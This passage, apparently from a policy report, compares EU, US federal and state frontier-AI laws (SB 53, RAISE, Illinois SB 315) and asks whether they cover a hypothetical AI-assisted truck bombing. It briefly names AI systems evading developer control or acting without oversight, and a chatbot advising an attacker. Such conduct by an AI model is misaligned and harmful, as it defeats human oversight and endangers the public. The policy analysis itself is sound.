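The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks. Heath, who compared European, British, American and UN efforts, concluded that only the AI Office has real power to enforce its rules, since it can demand access to a model and companies can face large fines.

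In the United States, the states have acted before Congress. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains the full text. The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report serious dangers or violations.

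SB 53 does not set a level of safety that companies must meet. An analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. A company may weaken its framework, or drop a safeguard it promised there, only if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

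The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Earlier drafts of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped both provisions to satisfy opponents, including several technology trade groups. Anthropic supported the bill.

New York and Illinois have written similar laws with tighter deadlines. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table draws on the text of New York's amendment (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The figures for Illinois fines come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate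 Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

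All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A company that made modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short.

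Federal rules are mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure, 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. The order mainly concerns cyberattacks. CAISI, the federal body that tested Kimi K3, also has agreements with several leading developers to examine their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as part of a shift by an administration that had given companies a relatively free hand.

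The government can also be much more forceful. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. So a company that declines a voluntary review still has reason to worry about what the government will do next. The company also cannot look up in advance what would satisfy the government.

On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, but *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans to create a 10-person board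 to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

### A bombing that kills 60 people

Suppose a man asks a frontier model how to build a truck bomb and where to park it, then follows the advice and kills 60 people at a market. Whether SB 53 covers this case depends on its two-part definition of "catastrophic risk".

The first part requires that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The bombing meets this test.

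The second part is about what the model did. It must have done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The bombing appears to fall outside the definition because the bomb contained ordinary explosives and the man made the decisions, while the model followed his instructions. If so, the company would not have to report the bombing to the state or explain in its framework how it prevents such attacks. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition. The bombing might have met the definition if the man had added radioactive material on the model's expert advice, or had told an AI agent to organise the attack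 and left it to work alone.

Critics of the high casualty threshold are therefore focusing on the less important part of the definition. Breaking Defense compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the ISIS attacks in Paris, which killed 130. Even if a chatbot had advised all those attackers and California lowered its threshold to a single death, the rest of the definition would still exclude all four attacks.

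The definition also makes an exception for information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This writes into law the old objection that everything is already on the internet. The exception would be reasonable for a single fact copied from a textbook. It is much less clearly reasonable for a plan that a model has assembled from twenty sources and adapted to one person's skills, and the law does not explain how to treat such a plan. The trials in which novices did far better with AI than with a search engine suggest that a model's help can be much more useful than public sources alone.

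European and company rules have a similar gap. Heath found that neither the EU's code nor the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists as possible users of CBRN weapons. Britain's AISI tests for criminal misuse without naming terrorism. A bill before the US Congress would require intelligence officials to assess terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but would place no duty on the companies.

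Leaving conventional attacks out of these laws is defensible, because the laws deal with rare disasters that a frontier model might make possible, and ordinary bombings were possible long before AI. Attackers who choose familiar weapons may also need little help. Breaking Defense argues, however, that attacks of the same general kind differ enormously in how many people they kill, and that much of the difference comes from knowledge, planning and logistics. Its example, the Oklahoma City bombing, is inconclusive because the bombers learned from military training, manuals and a novel. But the example does show that better information can make a familiar weapon much deadlier, and the existing laws give companies no reason to measure whether their models provide such information.

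### Proposals for closing the gap

The simplest proposal is to test AI models for terrorist misuse as a separate category. Heath proposes that specialists from inside and outside the companies run the tests, with one version of the results for the public and another for people who need the sensitive details. Publishing scores would let customers and journalists compare companies, which would make reputation a stronger incentive to keep safeguards. It would also cost far less than most alternatives, because such tests already exist.

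Breaking Defense recommends that companies hire experts in conventional weapons and give these weapons similar priority to CBRN weapons. It also recommends stronger safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. These safeguards would hinder users like Boko Haram's AI units, which asked chatbots about captured equipment. But soldiers, mine-clearers and military historians read the same manuals, so companies would probably need to offer vetted access here as well.

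FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI lists can reliably get the model to help with cyberattacks or with CBRN or explosive weapons meant to cause mass casualties. Unlike SB 53, the standard covers the truck bomb, though it would not cover a shooting. Timm and colleagues say that a model could pass and still be insecure, but that failing shows its safeguards are behind the best available. Lawmakers could therefore require every large developer to do what some of its competitors already do, without having to decide how safe a model should be.

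Other proposals concern companies that run models they did not train. The state laws bind developers, so they generally don't cover a company that downloads an open-weight model and sells access to it. A new rule could require such hosts to add classifiers, keep records and check customers who run altered models at scale.

Lawmakers could also clarify liability. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the California and Illinois laws. The New York act gives victims no new right to sue, and it still lets a company argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. But none of these laws abolishes ordinary negligence claims. A legislature could make such claims more predictable by presuming a company negligent if it lacked safeguards that its main competitors used, and by giving some protection to a company that had them. Victims would still need to show that the missing safeguard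 contributed to the attack.

### Objections to stricter rules

Rules can burden small developers, who have fewer lawyers and less money for testing. Current state laws mostly avoid this through thresholds for computing power and revenue. But a model doesn't have to be large to help with a bombing, so any law that properly covered conventional attacks would have to reach smaller companies. Requiring them to run a cheap standard test and publish the score would be much easier to justify than requiring an annual audit.

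Large companies complain more about having to follow different rules in every state. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the result "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". So far the differences are modest. The three states define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and each can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. A federal proposal described in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, but it has not become law. A single national standard would be simpler, but if Congress removed the state duties before agreeing on replacements, companies would have fewer obligations than they do now.

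A rule can also test the wrong thing. Companies that know in advance which jailbreaks will be tested may fix those and neglect the rest. A law passed this year may describe models that nobody uses by the time it takes effect. Amodei complained in June that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may need to act. FAR.AI intends to revise its standard as attacks and defences change. A law could refer to such a standard and let a technical body update it, although that body would need protection from the companies it was judging.

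Some people object more to the government's role than to the safeguards. Officials who can decide which questions about explosives an AI may answer could later restrict questions about encryption or protest tactics. A narrow law that names the forbidden subjects and lets companies appeal carries less of this risk than informal pressure, which leaves courts little to review. Breaking Defense goes further than most, recommending that companies work with police and intelligence agencies to identify suspicious accounts even when the conversations break none of the company's rules. That could prevent attacks, but it would expose lawful conversations to government scrutiny. The same article lists compulsory surveillance among the measures the industry should fear.

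Rules are hardest to enforce on foreign models. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state, including one from a large Chinese developer. The state can fine a company that has offices or customers there, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. National rules therefore have the most effect on the strongest hosted models, which come mainly from American companies. They do much less to keep people from getting advice about guns and simple bombs, which weaker models can also give.
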